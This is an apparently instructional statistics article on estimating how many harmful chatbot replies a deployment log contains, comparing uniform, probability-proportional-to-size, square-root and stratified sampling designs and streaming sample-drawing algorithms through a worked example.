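# Estimating harmful-output rates from deployment logs with unequal-probability sampling and difference estimators

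## Counting harmful outputs in a deployment log

An AI company that runs a chatbot keeps a log of its conversations, often millions a day. A small share contain a harmful output, meaning a reply that breaks a written rule, such as one that helps a user plan an assault or contains sexual content the company forbids. The company's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator may want to know how many such replies the log contains. Trained reviewers can usually tell whether a conversation contains one by reading it, but they cannot read millions, so they have to estimate the count from a sample. This is a problem in survey statistics, the field that estimates a country's unemployment from a sample of its households.

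Two methods from survey statistics suit this problem. Probability-proportional-to-size (PPS) sampling selects records with probability proportional to a known number, such as a risk score, then gives the risky ones less weight so that they do not inflate the total. The difference estimator uses a judge, which is an automated classifier or language model, to predict whether each record in the log is harmful. It then corrects the judge's total using human verdicts on a sample. Both methods are attractive because the simpler approach of reading records picked uniformly at random gives very poor estimates when harm is rare.

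### The total and the rate

Take the log as a fixed list of N records. Statisticians call such a list a finite population. Give record i the value yᵢ = 1 if it meets the written definition of harm and yᵢ = 0 if it does not. Then

T = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N

is the number of harmful records, and T/N is the harmful-output rate. Nothing here is random. The log contains some number of harmful records, and T is that number whether or not anyone ever finds it out.

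The company can count N exactly, so it can convert an estimated rate into an estimated total, or a total into a rate. A rate that seems small can correspond to a total that seems large. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week of December 2025, applied its rates to an imagined chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, a rate below 0.1% gave about 76,000 conversations a day with a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

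### Turns, conversations, accounts and views

A record can be a single turn (one chatbot reply), a whole conversation, an account, or a view of a piece of content. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted.

Suppose a log has 10 million conversations of five replies each, from 2 million accounts, and 1,000 of the conversations contain at least one harmful reply. If each of those 1,000 has exactly one harmful reply and comes from a different account, the harmful rate is 1 in 10,000 per conversation, 1 in 50,000 per reply and 1 in 2,000 per account. If 20 accounts instead produce all 1,000 and every reply in them is harmful, the rate per conversation stays the same, but the rate per reply rises to 1 in 10,000 and the rate per account falls to 1 in 100,000.

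Real logs show this bunching. In *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models, 211 users sent one jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its restrictions) 3,903 times, on average more than 18 times each. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged about 62% of the replies. The models are out of date, but people who find a jailbreak that works probably still repeat it.

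The choice of unit can even change which of two products looks worse. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged toxic chatbot output in 3.2% of turns and 5.8% of conversations. Conversations averaged 4.62 turns, so those with any toxic output had roughly two and a half toxic turns on average. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged Claude more often than Grok by turn (6.4% against 3.7%) but slightly less often by conversation (4.8% against 5.2%). The Claude sample had only 946 conversations, so the reversal is weak evidence about Claude, but it still illustrates why the unit matters.

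Per-account rates tend to be higher than per-message rates, since an active user sends many messages and one qualifying message is enough to count the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure signs of distress in conversations rather than harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. For suicide, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these are less comparable because the message figure also includes implicit indicators.

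Social platforms have mostly settled on the view. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest runs daily. If item j received Cⱼ views, and Yⱼ is 1 when it breaks the policy, their target is

(sum of Cⱼ × Yⱼ) / (sum of Cⱼ),

so that a violating post with a million views counts a million times and one that nobody saw counts for nothing. Meta's *Prevalence* adopts the same unit for content on Facebook and Instagram, on the assumption that the damage grows with the number of views. For fake accounts Meta switches to the share of monthly active accounts, because there it assumes that the damage grows with the number of fakes, seen or unseen. A private chat usually has one reader, which makes views less useful for a chatbot, at least until users start to publish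 what it wrote.

The right unit depends on the purpose. An auditor needs to count accounts to estimate how many people a chatbot has harmed, but turns to estimate how often the model fails per reply. The auditor has to choose the unit before drawing the sample, and readers learn very little from a rate that a company quotes without its unit.

### Frame, inclusion probability and reference label

The sampling frame is the list of records from which the sample can be drawn, and it is often shorter than the log. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic using only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex, and conversations with file attachments.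 They note that their rates are most representative of the remaining traffic.

Each record in the frame has an inclusion probability, πᵢ, which is the chance that it enters the sample. The auditor sets these probabilities in advance. In a uniform sample of n records from N, every πᵢ equals n/N. The probabilities can also differ between records, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero.

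Much of what human reviewers see has no known inclusion probability because it reached them through a complaint, an automated flag or somebody's hunch. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested how much this matters on PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations in which users had scored every reply. They drew samples in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be selected as the others, then averaged the scores as if the sampling had been uniform. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed but the bias persisted. Coverage, the share of repeated samples in which a nominal 95% interval captures the true value, fell well below 95%.

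Each sampled record then receives a reference label, usually from a trained person. The auditor treats this label as the truth. Meta may have two people review a sample and a third break ties, and it warns that reviewers still make mistakes.

### Where the randomness comes from

A different sample would have given a different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the samples that the auditor's procedure could have produced. In design-based inference, the records and their y values are fixed, and the random draw of the sample is the only source of chance.

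A common alternative is to assume that each record is an independent draw from a source with a stable probability p of harm. Williams and colleagues assume this in their statistical tests, which makes some sense because they want to forecast the rates of models not yet released. For an audit of a past log, the assumption is doubtful, because users repeat themselves, jailbreaks spread through forums, and the company changes its filters. It is also unnecessary. A uniform random sample of conversations remains valid despite these changes, because the auditor's random numbers do not depend on anything the users did. Kawano and colleagues prefer the design-based reading for much the same reason. It needs no assumption about a hypothetical wider population, so it remains meaningful when systems and users change.

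When a uniform sample is small relative to the log, the two approaches give almost the same standard error, which may be why people seldom distinguish them. The standard errors differ if someone reads the entire log and finds 1,000 harmful records. The design-based standard error is then zero, because T is known. If the records are treated as independent draws, the count still has a standard error of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) as an estimate of what the source tends to produce, because another week from the same source would have given a different count. The design-based approach fits a question about the log itself, such as how many harmful records there were in March. The question of how often the model causes harm is closer to the independent-draws approach, which requires justifying the assumption that the source is stable.

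### A log with 1,000 harmful conversations

One example is enough to compare the methods. The log has 10,000,000 conversations, and each conversation is one unit. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, a rate of 1 in 10,000. A judge has scored every conversation and flagged 1,000, of which 900 are harmful. People can label 10,000 conversations.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
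| Judge does not flag | 100 | 9,998,900 | 9,999,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The judge's missed harm is the 100 harmful conversations it did not flag, about 1 in 100,000 of the almost ten million unflagged conversations. The judge's raw total happens to be exactly right because its 100 false alarms cancel its 100 misses, but the auditor cannot know that without labels.

Set the judge aside for now and draw the 10,000 conversations uniformly. Each has an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000, so each harmful conversation in the sample stands for 1,000 in the log, and the estimated total is 1,000 times the number found. The expected number found is

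10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

About 37% of such samples contain no harmful conversations, so the auditor's estimate is zero. Another 37% contain one, which gives the correct estimate of 1,000. About 18% contain two, which gives an estimate of 2,000, and the remaining 8% give an estimate of 3,000 or more. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all possible samples is exactly 1,000, but an auditor has only one sample, and its estimate can be far from the true count.

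With p = T/N, the standard error of the estimated total is, to a very close approximation,

N × √[ (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n ] = 10,000,000 × √[ 0.999 × 0.00009999 / 10,000 ] ≈ 999.

The standard error is as large as the total. The factor 1 − n/N, the finite population correction, shrinks to zero as the sample grows to include the whole log, but it makes no practical difference at this sample size.

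Content moderators have had the same problem. Torabi (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks*, describes a large network where between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the items left after automated removal broke the rules, and where people could label a few thousand items. Even with items chosen carefully, there could be many days when reviewers found no violations, so the network began reporting an upper bound on the violation rate.

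Adding labels reduces the error slowly. When harm is rare, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by the total) is close to one over the square root of the number of harmful conversations the auditor expects to find. Doubling the number of labels to 20,000 lowers it from 100% to about 71%. To reach 10%, the auditor must expect to find 100 harmful conversations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 1,000,000 labels, or some 909,000 with the finite population correction. Reading a million conversations at two minutes each takes more than 33,000 hours.

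Sampling whole accounts may be easier to arrange than sampling conversations, but it can make the estimate less precise when harmful conversations are concentrated in a few accounts. That concentration does not affect the precision of a uniform sample of conversations. In the earlier example, 20 of the 2 million accounts have 50 harmful conversations each. A uniform sample of 2,000 accounts contains about 10,000 conversations, so the auditor reads as much as before. About 98% of such samples include none of the 20 accounts and give an estimate of zero, while a sample that includes one of them gives an estimate of 50,000. The standard error is about 7,000.

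### OpenAI's production rates

OpenAI has published such rates for its model GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 assistant turns, Williams and colleagues report 110.2 for disallowed sexual content, 39.0 for hate, 11.4 for help with non-violent wrongdoing and 3.7 for unsafe assistance involving self-harm. The rate of 10 per 100,000 in the example above is therefore ordinary, allowing for the difference between turns and conversations.

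The GPT-5.4 figures come from about 700,000 conversations, and those for each of three earlier models come from about 200,000. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded the final assistant turn of each conversation instead of human labelers, so any mistakes it made affect the rates. Sample size matters at these low frequencies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that the true rate must be roughly 3 in 100,000 for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing even one case.

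At a self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the GPT-5.4 sample of 700,000 machine grades would contain about 26 self-harm cases, giving a relative standard error of about 20%. For sexual content, with about 770 cases, the relative standard error is under 4%. If the sample had instead been 10,000 human labels, the expected number of self-harm cases would have been 0.37.

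## Sampling in proportion to size or risk

The uniform sample of 10,000 conversations performed poorly because it did not use the judge. On average it contains only one of the 1,000 flagged conversations, and an auditor looking for harm would rather read many more. Reading more of them does not bias the estimate as long as the auditor knows each conversation's chance of selection and divides its result by that chance. For example, a conversation with a 1 in 2 chance of selection counts as two.

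### Drawing with replacement

Berger and Tillé (2009), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities*, trace the idea to a 1943 paper by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. The auditor makes n separate draws from the whole log and puts each record back afterwards, so the same record can come up twice. On every draw, record i has probability qᵢ, and the qᵢ add up to 1. The auditor labels the record, divides the label by its qᵢ, and averages the results. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator:

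estimated T = (1/n) × (sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over the n draws).

The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. A single draw gives the value yᵢ/qᵢ with probability qᵢ, so its expected value is

Σ qᵢ × (yᵢ/qᵢ) = Σ yᵢ = T,

and an average of n such draws has the same expected value. The qᵢ cancel whatever they are, so a foolish choice of probabilities gives a noisy estimate but not a biased one. The exception is a harmful record with qᵢ = 0, which drops out of the sum. An auditor who read only flagged conversations could count the 900 harmful ones perfectly and would never learn of the other 100.

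Because the draws are independent, the variance is

(1/n) × Σ qᵢ (yᵢ/qᵢ − T)² = (1/n) × (Σ yᵢ²/qᵢ − T²).

This variance depends on every y in the log, so the auditor has to estimate it from the spread of the n sampled ratios. The sum of their squared deviations from their average, divided by n(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate.

### Drawing without replacement

Nobody learns anything from labeling the same conversation twice. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which each record appears at most once. Record i now has an inclusion probability πᵢ, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

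estimated T = sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled records.

For the proof, let Iᵢ be 1 if record i enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then Σ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the whole log. Only the Iᵢ are random, and each has expected value πᵢ, so the expected value of the estimate is Σ yᵢ = T. The proof again requires every πᵢ to be positive, but the selections do not have to be independent.

The variance does depend on how the selections go together. If πᵢⱼ is the chance that records i and j both enter the sample (with πᵢᵢ = πᵢ), it is

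Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × yᵢyⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ).

Suppose the auditor decides on each record separately, as if tossing a differently weighted coin for each. Then πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ for any two different records, their terms vanish, and the variance is Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ. For a yes/no label this becomes

sum over the harmful records of (1/πᵢ − 1).

Each harmful record adds its weight minus one to the variance, and harmless records add nothing. With uniform sampling, there are 1,000 harmful conversations of weight 1,000, so the variance is 1,000 × 999 and the standard error is about 1,000, as before. Coin-tossing makes the sample size random. Designs that fix the sample size have a slightly different variance, but the difference is too small to matter in the running example.

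### Views and money

On each draw, PPS sampling selects record i with probability qᵢ, which is proportional to the record's known size xᵢ. Each record adds a term to the Hansen–Hurwitz variance that grows with the gap between yᵢ/qᵢ and the true total T. If x were exactly proportional to y, every ratio would equal T and one draw would give the exact total, and when x is nearly proportional to y, a few draws give a good estimate.

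An accountant who wants the true total of 100,000 invoices faces a similar problem. The accountant has a recorded amount for each invoice, most of these amounts are right or nearly right, and a large invoice can contain a larger error than a small one.

Views are the nearest equivalent for published content. Suppose that the target is the number of views that went to violating posts, that 1% of posts get 1,000 views each and the rest get one view each, and that violating posts are rare and as popular as the others. The variance under uniform sampling of posts is then larger than under sampling in proportion to views by a factor of

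(average of squared views) / (average views)² = 10,001 / 10.99² ≈ 83.

An auditor sampling posts uniformly would need 83 times as many labels for the same precision.

Sampling by views removes only the variance that comes from differences in popularity, because it is still unknown whether a sampled post violates the policy. If 1 in 10,000 views goes to a violating post, 10,000 draws in proportion to views yield one violation on average, the same as in the uniform sample of conversations.

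### Why a harm label is different

A chatbot log with one reader per conversation has no view counts to use, so the obvious size measure is the risk score. Sampling in proportion to that score would draw a conversation with a 90% predicted chance of harm 90 times as often as one with a 1% chance, even though every harmful conversation adds exactly 1 to the total. No score available before reading can be proportional to a 0-or-1 label unless it already identifies which conversations are harmful.

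The loss is easy to calculate for an ideal score. Call a score perfectly calibrated if, among the records with score p, exactly a share p are harmful. The scores pᵢ then add up to T. For a yes/no label yᵢ² equals yᵢ, and if records with the same score have the same qᵢ, calibration allows pᵢ to replace yᵢ in the sum. The Hansen–Hurwitz variance becomes

(1/n) × (Σ pᵢ/qᵢ − T²).

Uniform draws have qᵢ = 1/N, so Σ pᵢ/qᵢ = N × Σ pᵢ = NT. Draws in proportion to the score have qᵢ = pᵢ/T, so each of the N terms pᵢ/qᵢ equals T, and the sum is again NT. The variance is therefore (NT − T²)/n in both cases, and sampling in proportion to a perfectly calibrated score gives no gain over uniform sampling. If calibration holds only on average, so that each pᵢ is a true probability and the labels vary around it, the same algebra gives equal expected variances.

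In the running example, the calibrated scores are 0.9 for a flagged conversation and about 1 in 100,000 for an unflagged one. If we make 10,000 draws in proportion to these scores, about 9,000 go to flagged conversations and about 8,100 are harmful, compared with an average of one in the uniform sample. The standard error is 1,000 in both cases. The number of harmful conversations in a sample is therefore a poor guide to its precision when the weights are unequal.

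A uniform sample usually gives an estimate of 0, 1,000 or 2,000. In about 99% of samples drawn in proportion to the scores, no missed harm turns up and the estimate is close to 900. In the other 1%, the sample includes a missed harm with a weight of about 10,000, so the estimate is nearly 11,000.

### The square-root rule

The same formula shows which probabilities are best. The auditor wants to make Σ pᵢ/qᵢ as small as possible while the qᵢ add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

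(Σ √pᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/qᵢ) × (Σ qᵢ) = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ,

and the two sides are equal only when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. The best draw therefore uses the square root of the predicted probability, and its variance is

(1/n) × [ (Σ √pᵢ)² − T² ].

If a conversation is 100 times as likely as another to be harmful, the auditor should draw it only 10 times as often. Drawing it 100 times as often would leave too few labels for the apparently safe conversations, which are individually unlikely to be harmful but very numerous. Drawing all conversations equally often would leave too few labels for the risky ones.

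When a group of Nᵍ records with the same score contains Tᵍ harmful ones, its share of Σ √pᵢ is √(NᵍTᵍ). For the running example this gives

√(1,000 × 900) + √(9,999,000 × 100) ≈ 949 + 31,621 = 32,570,

and the standard error is √[(32,570² − 1,000²)/10,000] ≈ 326. A uniform sample would need about 94,000 labels to do as well.

A simulation by Dobi and colleagues supports the square-root rule. They drew 10,000 items with chances proportional to views times a risk score raised to some power. Going from power 0 to power 1 narrowed the range of estimates by about 46%, and power 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Power 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as power 1. The best power they tried, 2, is consistent with the rule because their simulated score was not a probability. Under the distributions they used, the chance of a violation rises at low scores roughly as the score to the power 4.5, so its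 square root rises roughly as the score to the power 2.25.

*The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling* recounts an older rule by the statistician Ken Brewer, of which this one is a special case. When the estimator already uses the auditor's prediction for each record, the best inclusion probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction error. For a yes/no label with probability p, that is √(p(1 − p)). This is almost the same as √p when p is small, but for a conversation that is 90% likely to be harmful it is 0.3, while √p is 0.95. Plain Hansen–Hurwitz weighting does not subtract any prediction, so √p is the right choice there.

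The best sampling probabilities also depend on reading time. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) looks for the probabilities that minimise variance for a fixed cost instead of a fixed number of draws. If conversation i takes cᵢ minutes to read, and T² is small enough to ignore, the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ/cᵢ). If two conversations have equal risk and one takes four times as long to read, it should have half the chance of being drawn.

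### Reading every flagged conversation

A simpler design is almost as good. The auditor reads all 1,000 flagged conversations and uses the other 9,000 labels for a uniform sample of the unflagged ones. Flagged conversations have an inclusion probability of 1, so they add nothing to the variance. Each of the 100 unflagged harmful conversations has a weight of 1,111, so the variance is about 100 × 1,110 and the standard error is about 333.

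| Design, 10,000 labels or draws | Flagged | Not flagged | Weight of a missed harm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 9,999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to probability, with replacement | 9,000 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to square root, with replacement | 291 | 9,709 | 1,030 | 326 |
| All flagged, the rest uniform | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,111 | 333 |

The middle columns give the average number of labels or draws that go to each group.

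Uniform and proportional draws have the same standard error here only if the auditor draws with replacement, or if the sample is small enough that no inclusion probability reaches 1. With 10,000 labels and no replacement, drawing in proportion to probability would require each flagged conversation to have an inclusion probability of 9, which is impossible. The standard remedy, given by Berger and Tillé, is to set any inclusion probability above 1 to 1, so those records are always sampled, and to allocate the remaining labels by the same rule. All unflagged conversations have the same score, so the auditor reads every flagged conversation and samples the rest uniformly, and the standard error falls from 1,000 to 333. With only 1,000 labels, each flagged conversation would have an inclusion probability of 0.9, so no cap would be needed, and uniform and proportional draws would again have the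 same standard error, about 3,160.

Almost all the remaining error comes from the 100 harmful conversations that were not flagged. Even if the auditor already knew how many flagged conversations were harmful and used all 10,000 labels on the unflagged ones, the standard error would still be about 316. Stratified sampling, in which the auditor fixes in advance how many records to read from each group, comes close to this limit. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) describes the usual allocation, due to Jerzy Neyman, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the example, only about 94 labels go to flagged conversations, and the standard error is 319.

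So the choice between these designs can depend on things other than precision. Reading every flagged conversation is easy to explain and check, and the company may already have people doing it. It also gives an exact count of the flagged harm, so only the missed harm needs estimating. However, about 91% of the samples drawn under this design contain no missed harm, and their estimate is exactly 900.

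A better score would improve the estimate more than a better way of using the current score. Suppose the judge also ranked the unflagged conversations, and the riskiest 1% of them contained 90 of the 100 missed harms. The square-root rule would then reduce the standard error to about 139 with the same 10,000 labels. If the judge produced a full range of scores and the company gives its auditor only the flags, it may be withholding most of the information that would make the sample efficient.

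### When the score is wrong or predicts something else

A real score is never perfectly calibrated. Suppose the auditor believes that 1 in a million unflagged conversations is harmful, when the true figure is 1 in 100,000. Under the square-root rule, this mistake moves some labels from unflagged to flagged conversations and raises the standard error from 326 to about 332. If the auditor instead draws conversations with replacement, in proportion to their estimated probability of harm, the standard error rises from 1,000 to about 3,000, because unflagged conversations get only a tenth of the chance of selection they should have had. Both estimates remain unbiased.

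Auditors also tend to use one sample for several kinds of harm, and a score that predicts sexual content may be unrelated to bad medical advice. If a second harm also occurs in 1,000 conversations but is unrelated to the flags, a uniform sample would estimate its total with a standard error of about 1,000. The standard error is about 1,015 with the square-root design, about 1,054 when auditors read every flagged conversation, and about 3,160 with proportional draws with replacement. The square-root design and reading every flagged conversation lose little precision because both keep most of the labels for ordinary conversations. Skalnes and Oberst likewise point out that uniform sampling can beat weighted sampling when the weights come from a very bad predictor.

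Berger and Tillé suggest that a survey-taker might drop the weights and use the plain sample average when a variable is unrelated to the inclusion probabilities. The bias of that average is proportional to the covariance between the variable and the inclusion probability, so it vanishes when the two are unrelated. An auditor would be unwise to rely on this, because whether a harm is unrelated to the score is usually something the auditor needs the sample to find out, and the weights protect the estimate from bias if the auditor guesses wrong.

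### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to weighting by inclusion probability is a story in *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971). A circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample. They compromise by giving Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a 1/4900 chance. The draw picks Sambo, and the owner is happy.

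The statistician then applies the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes and the herd weighs 200, the estimate for the whole herd is 4.04 tonnes. If the draw had picked the big elephant Jumbo, the statistician would have multiplied his weight by 4,900, so a 6-tonne Jumbo would give an estimate of 29,400 tonnes. The estimator is unbiased because the very high estimates in 1% of samples balance the very low ones in the other 99%. But as the commentary *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out, the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample. An elephant other than Sambo would have to weigh about 41 kilograms to give an estimate near 200 tonnes.

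Drawing conversations with replacement, in proportion to the judge's probability, has a milder form of the same fault. It gives one estimate in 99% of samples and a very different one in the rest, although the average over all samples is correct.

*Selected Works in Probability and Statistics* reprints Basu's essay with comments from other statisticians. J. C. Koop blamed the selection probabilities, arguing that because the owner had a list of old weights, the statistician should have made each elephant's chance of selection proportional to its old weight. If all the elephants had grown by the same factor, the estimate would then have been exactly right whichever elephant was selected. This is the usual argument for PPS, with old weight as the size measure.

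Jaroslav Hájek kept the bad probabilities and changed the estimator. If Aᵢ is the old weight of elephant i, Hájek's ratio estimate is

(total of all Aᵢ) × (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sample) / (sum of Aᵢ/πᵢ over the sample).

With one elephant in the sample, πᵢ cancels, and the ratio estimate is the old total multiplied by that elephant's present weight and divided by its old weight. For Sambo, this is 50 times his present weight, as the owner wanted, and for Jumbo it is also a sensible number. The estimate is slightly biased, but Hájek considered this a minor drawback. He thought unbiasedness was useful only because a badly biased estimate is bound to be poor.

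Setting every Aᵢ to 1 gives the form that people now usually call the Hájek estimator:

estimated T = N × (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/πᵢ).

The Hájek estimator divides by an estimate of the number of records, even though the auditor knows the true number, N. This can help because when a sample's weights sum to more than N, they inflate both the numerator and the denominator, so the errors partly cancel. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) lists the conditions that favour the Hájek estimator: values that lie close to their average, a sample size that varies, or large values that tend to have small inclusion probabilities. In the paper's simulations, with inclusion probabilities from 1% to 99%, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's mean squared error was 1.6 to 4.3 times the Hájek estimator's.

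The Hájek form helps little when harm is rare. Its advantage in those simulations was largest when the average outcome was 75% and smallest when it was 25%, and a harmful-output rate is thousands of times lower than that. Nearly all the labels are zero, so errors in the total weight have almost no effect on the estimate. Under the square-root design, the Hájek form gives a standard error of 326, the same as before. When the auditor reads every flagged conversation and a fixed number of the others, the weights always add up to 10,000,000 and the two estimators are identical. The Hájek form is more useful for estimating an average such as a satisfaction score, or the rate within a group of unknown size, such as conversations about medication.

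These replies did not satisfy Basu. He argued that if Koop knew the elephants had all grown by about the same factor, he could weigh any elephant he liked, and the random draw would only let him tell customers that his estimate was unbiased. Basu accepted that a random sample is sometimes needed to protect against unknown biases, but he saw no sense in unequal probabilities in any situation.

He was probably right about the circus, where the owner had a weight for every elephant and a trustworthy trainer. An auditor has no comparable information about each conversation, because the judge gives practically the same score to 100 harmful conversations and 9,998,900 harmless ones. George Barnard's comment on the essay fits this case better. He defended Horvitz–Thompson for surveys in which little is known in advance about most of the individual units, as is true of the unflagged conversations.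 The probabilities are unequal because the auditor has reason to treat the flagged conversations differently, but the auditor has no reason to prefer one unflagged conversation to another.

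## Drawing the sample from a live log

The designs above assume that the auditor has the whole log, with every score, before drawing the sample. A live log grows all day, so the auditor does not know N or the sum of the scores until the day is over. The drawing procedure determines how soon reviewers can start reading and what the auditor must save to compute the inclusion probabilities later.

### Poisson sampling

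Poisson sampling is the weighted coin toss from the previous section. As each record arrives, the computer draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and selects the record if uᵢ is less than πᵢ. Each decision is immediate, so reviewers can start reading while the rest of the day's log is still coming in. The auditor saves πᵢ with each selected record.

The square-root rule sets πᵢ to n√pᵢ/S, where S is the sum of √pᵢ over the whole log. The auditor doesn't know S until midnight, but can use yesterday's value instead. The estimate stays unbiased because the auditor still knows every πᵢ, though if traffic has grown by 20%, the reviewers get about 12,000 conversations instead of 10,000.

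*Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (Cohen, 2015) gives a way to avoid guessing S. The computer saves each selected record's weight and random number uᵢ, along with a running total of all the weights. As the total grows, every πᵢ falls, and the computer discards any record whose uᵢ is no longer below its πᵢ. At midnight the sample is the same one the auditor would have drawn if they had known S from the start, but the reviewers have to wait until then for the final list.

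Either way, the sample size is random, with variance Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). In the running example, its standard deviation is about 100, so on most days the reviewers get between 9,800 and 10,200 conversations. With a budget of 100 labels, the standard deviation would be about 10, a tenth of the budget, which is harder to plan for.

### Conditional Poisson sampling

Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the size. The computer tosses all the coins, throws the whole sample away unless it contains exactly n records, and tries again. In the running example about 1 attempt in 250 succeeds. Rejecting samples changes the inclusion probabilities slightly, so Skalnes and Oberst first use an algorithm from 1994 to find coin probabilities pᵢ that produce the intended πᵢ after the rejections. (In this procedure pᵢ is a coin's probability, not a predicted probability of harm.)

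They also avoid the repeated attempts. Let Z(i, m) be the chance that the coins for records i to N give exactly m heads. The computer starts at the last record and works backwards with

Z(i, m) = pᵢ × Z(i+1, m−1) + (1 − pᵢ) × Z(i+1, m).

It then goes forward through the log. If it still has m records to select when it reaches record i, it selects that record with probability pᵢ × Z(i+1, m−1) / Z(i, m). Because the first pass runs backwards, the log has to be complete before sampling starts.

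Setting this up took Skalnes and Oberst between 0.4 and 17 seconds for samples of 1,000 from at most 190,046 records. But the table of Z values has about nN entries, and they calculate that it would take up about 800 gigabytes for 10,000 records out of 10 million, the size of the running example. Plain rejection seems more practical at that size. It takes about 2.5 billion coin tosses, a modest job for a computer, and even without the 1994 correction a flagged conversation's inclusion probability would be off by only about 0.002%. The auditor has to save only the πᵢ of the sampled records, because the variance estimator Skalnes and Oberst recommend uses no others.

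### When a fixed size helps

Under Poisson sampling, an unusually large sample tends to give an unusually large estimate, simply because it adds up more terms. Fixing the size removes this source of error. Let zᵢ be the value whose total the auditor estimates from the sample. This is yᵢ for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and the judge's error on record i for the difference estimator. Skalnes and Oberst show that in large samples the variance falls by

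(Σ zᵢ(1 − πᵢ))² / Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

The numerator is the squared covariance between the estimate and the sample size, and the denominator is the variance of the sample size. The expression cannot be negative, so the fixed-size design never has the larger asymptotic variance.

For a rare harm the gain is negligible. According to the formula, with uniform probabilities and yes/no labels, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the harmful-output rate, which is 1 in 10,000 in the running example. Under the square-root rule, it falls by about 55 from about 105,000. An auditor counting rare harms with Horvitz–Thompson can use whichever of the two designs is more convenient.

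Fixing the sample size helps substantially when the average zᵢ is far from zero, for instance when a predictor's errors are mostly in one direction. In a simulation where Skalnes and Oberst gave the predictor a constant bias, it reduced the root mean squared error by 30%. They also estimated average income in four US states with a predictor trained on California. Fixing the size reduced the error by 3% in Alabama and 4% in Oregon, where the predictor overestimated most, and made no significant difference in Massachusetts or Texas. The fixed-size design was not significantly worse than Poisson sampling in any of their experiments.

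In one experiment, simple random sampling had less error than both Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling. The task was to estimate approval of Donald Trump from a Pew survey, and the researchers had deliberately biased the predictor by adding 3 to its log-odds, so that it predicted 65% approval when the truth was 30%. Conditional Poisson sampling had 13% less error than Poisson sampling but 86% more than simple random sampling. The predictor also set the inclusion probabilities, which were highest for the respondents it was least sure about. After the shift, it gave a respondent with a 5% chance of approving about a 50% chance, and a respondent with a 50% chance about a 95% chance. The second respondent was then roughly a tenth as likely to be selected as the first, so the labels went largely to people whose answers were easy to predict. The same shift did less damage for Joe Biden, where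 the predictor overestimated approval by 35% instead of 115%, and conditional Poisson sampling had 11% less error than simple random sampling.

### One pass with random keys

Weighted reservoir sampling selects a fixed number of records in one pass, even when N is unknown. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) describes the algorithm, which Efraimidis devised with Paul Spirakis. For each record, the algorithm draws a random number uᵢ and calculates a key, uᵢ^(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the record's weight. The reservoir holds the n records with the largest keys so far. Once it is full, a new record replaces the one with the smallest key only if the new record's key is larger. Many programs instead use −ln(uᵢ)/wᵢ and keep the smallest keys, which selects the same records.

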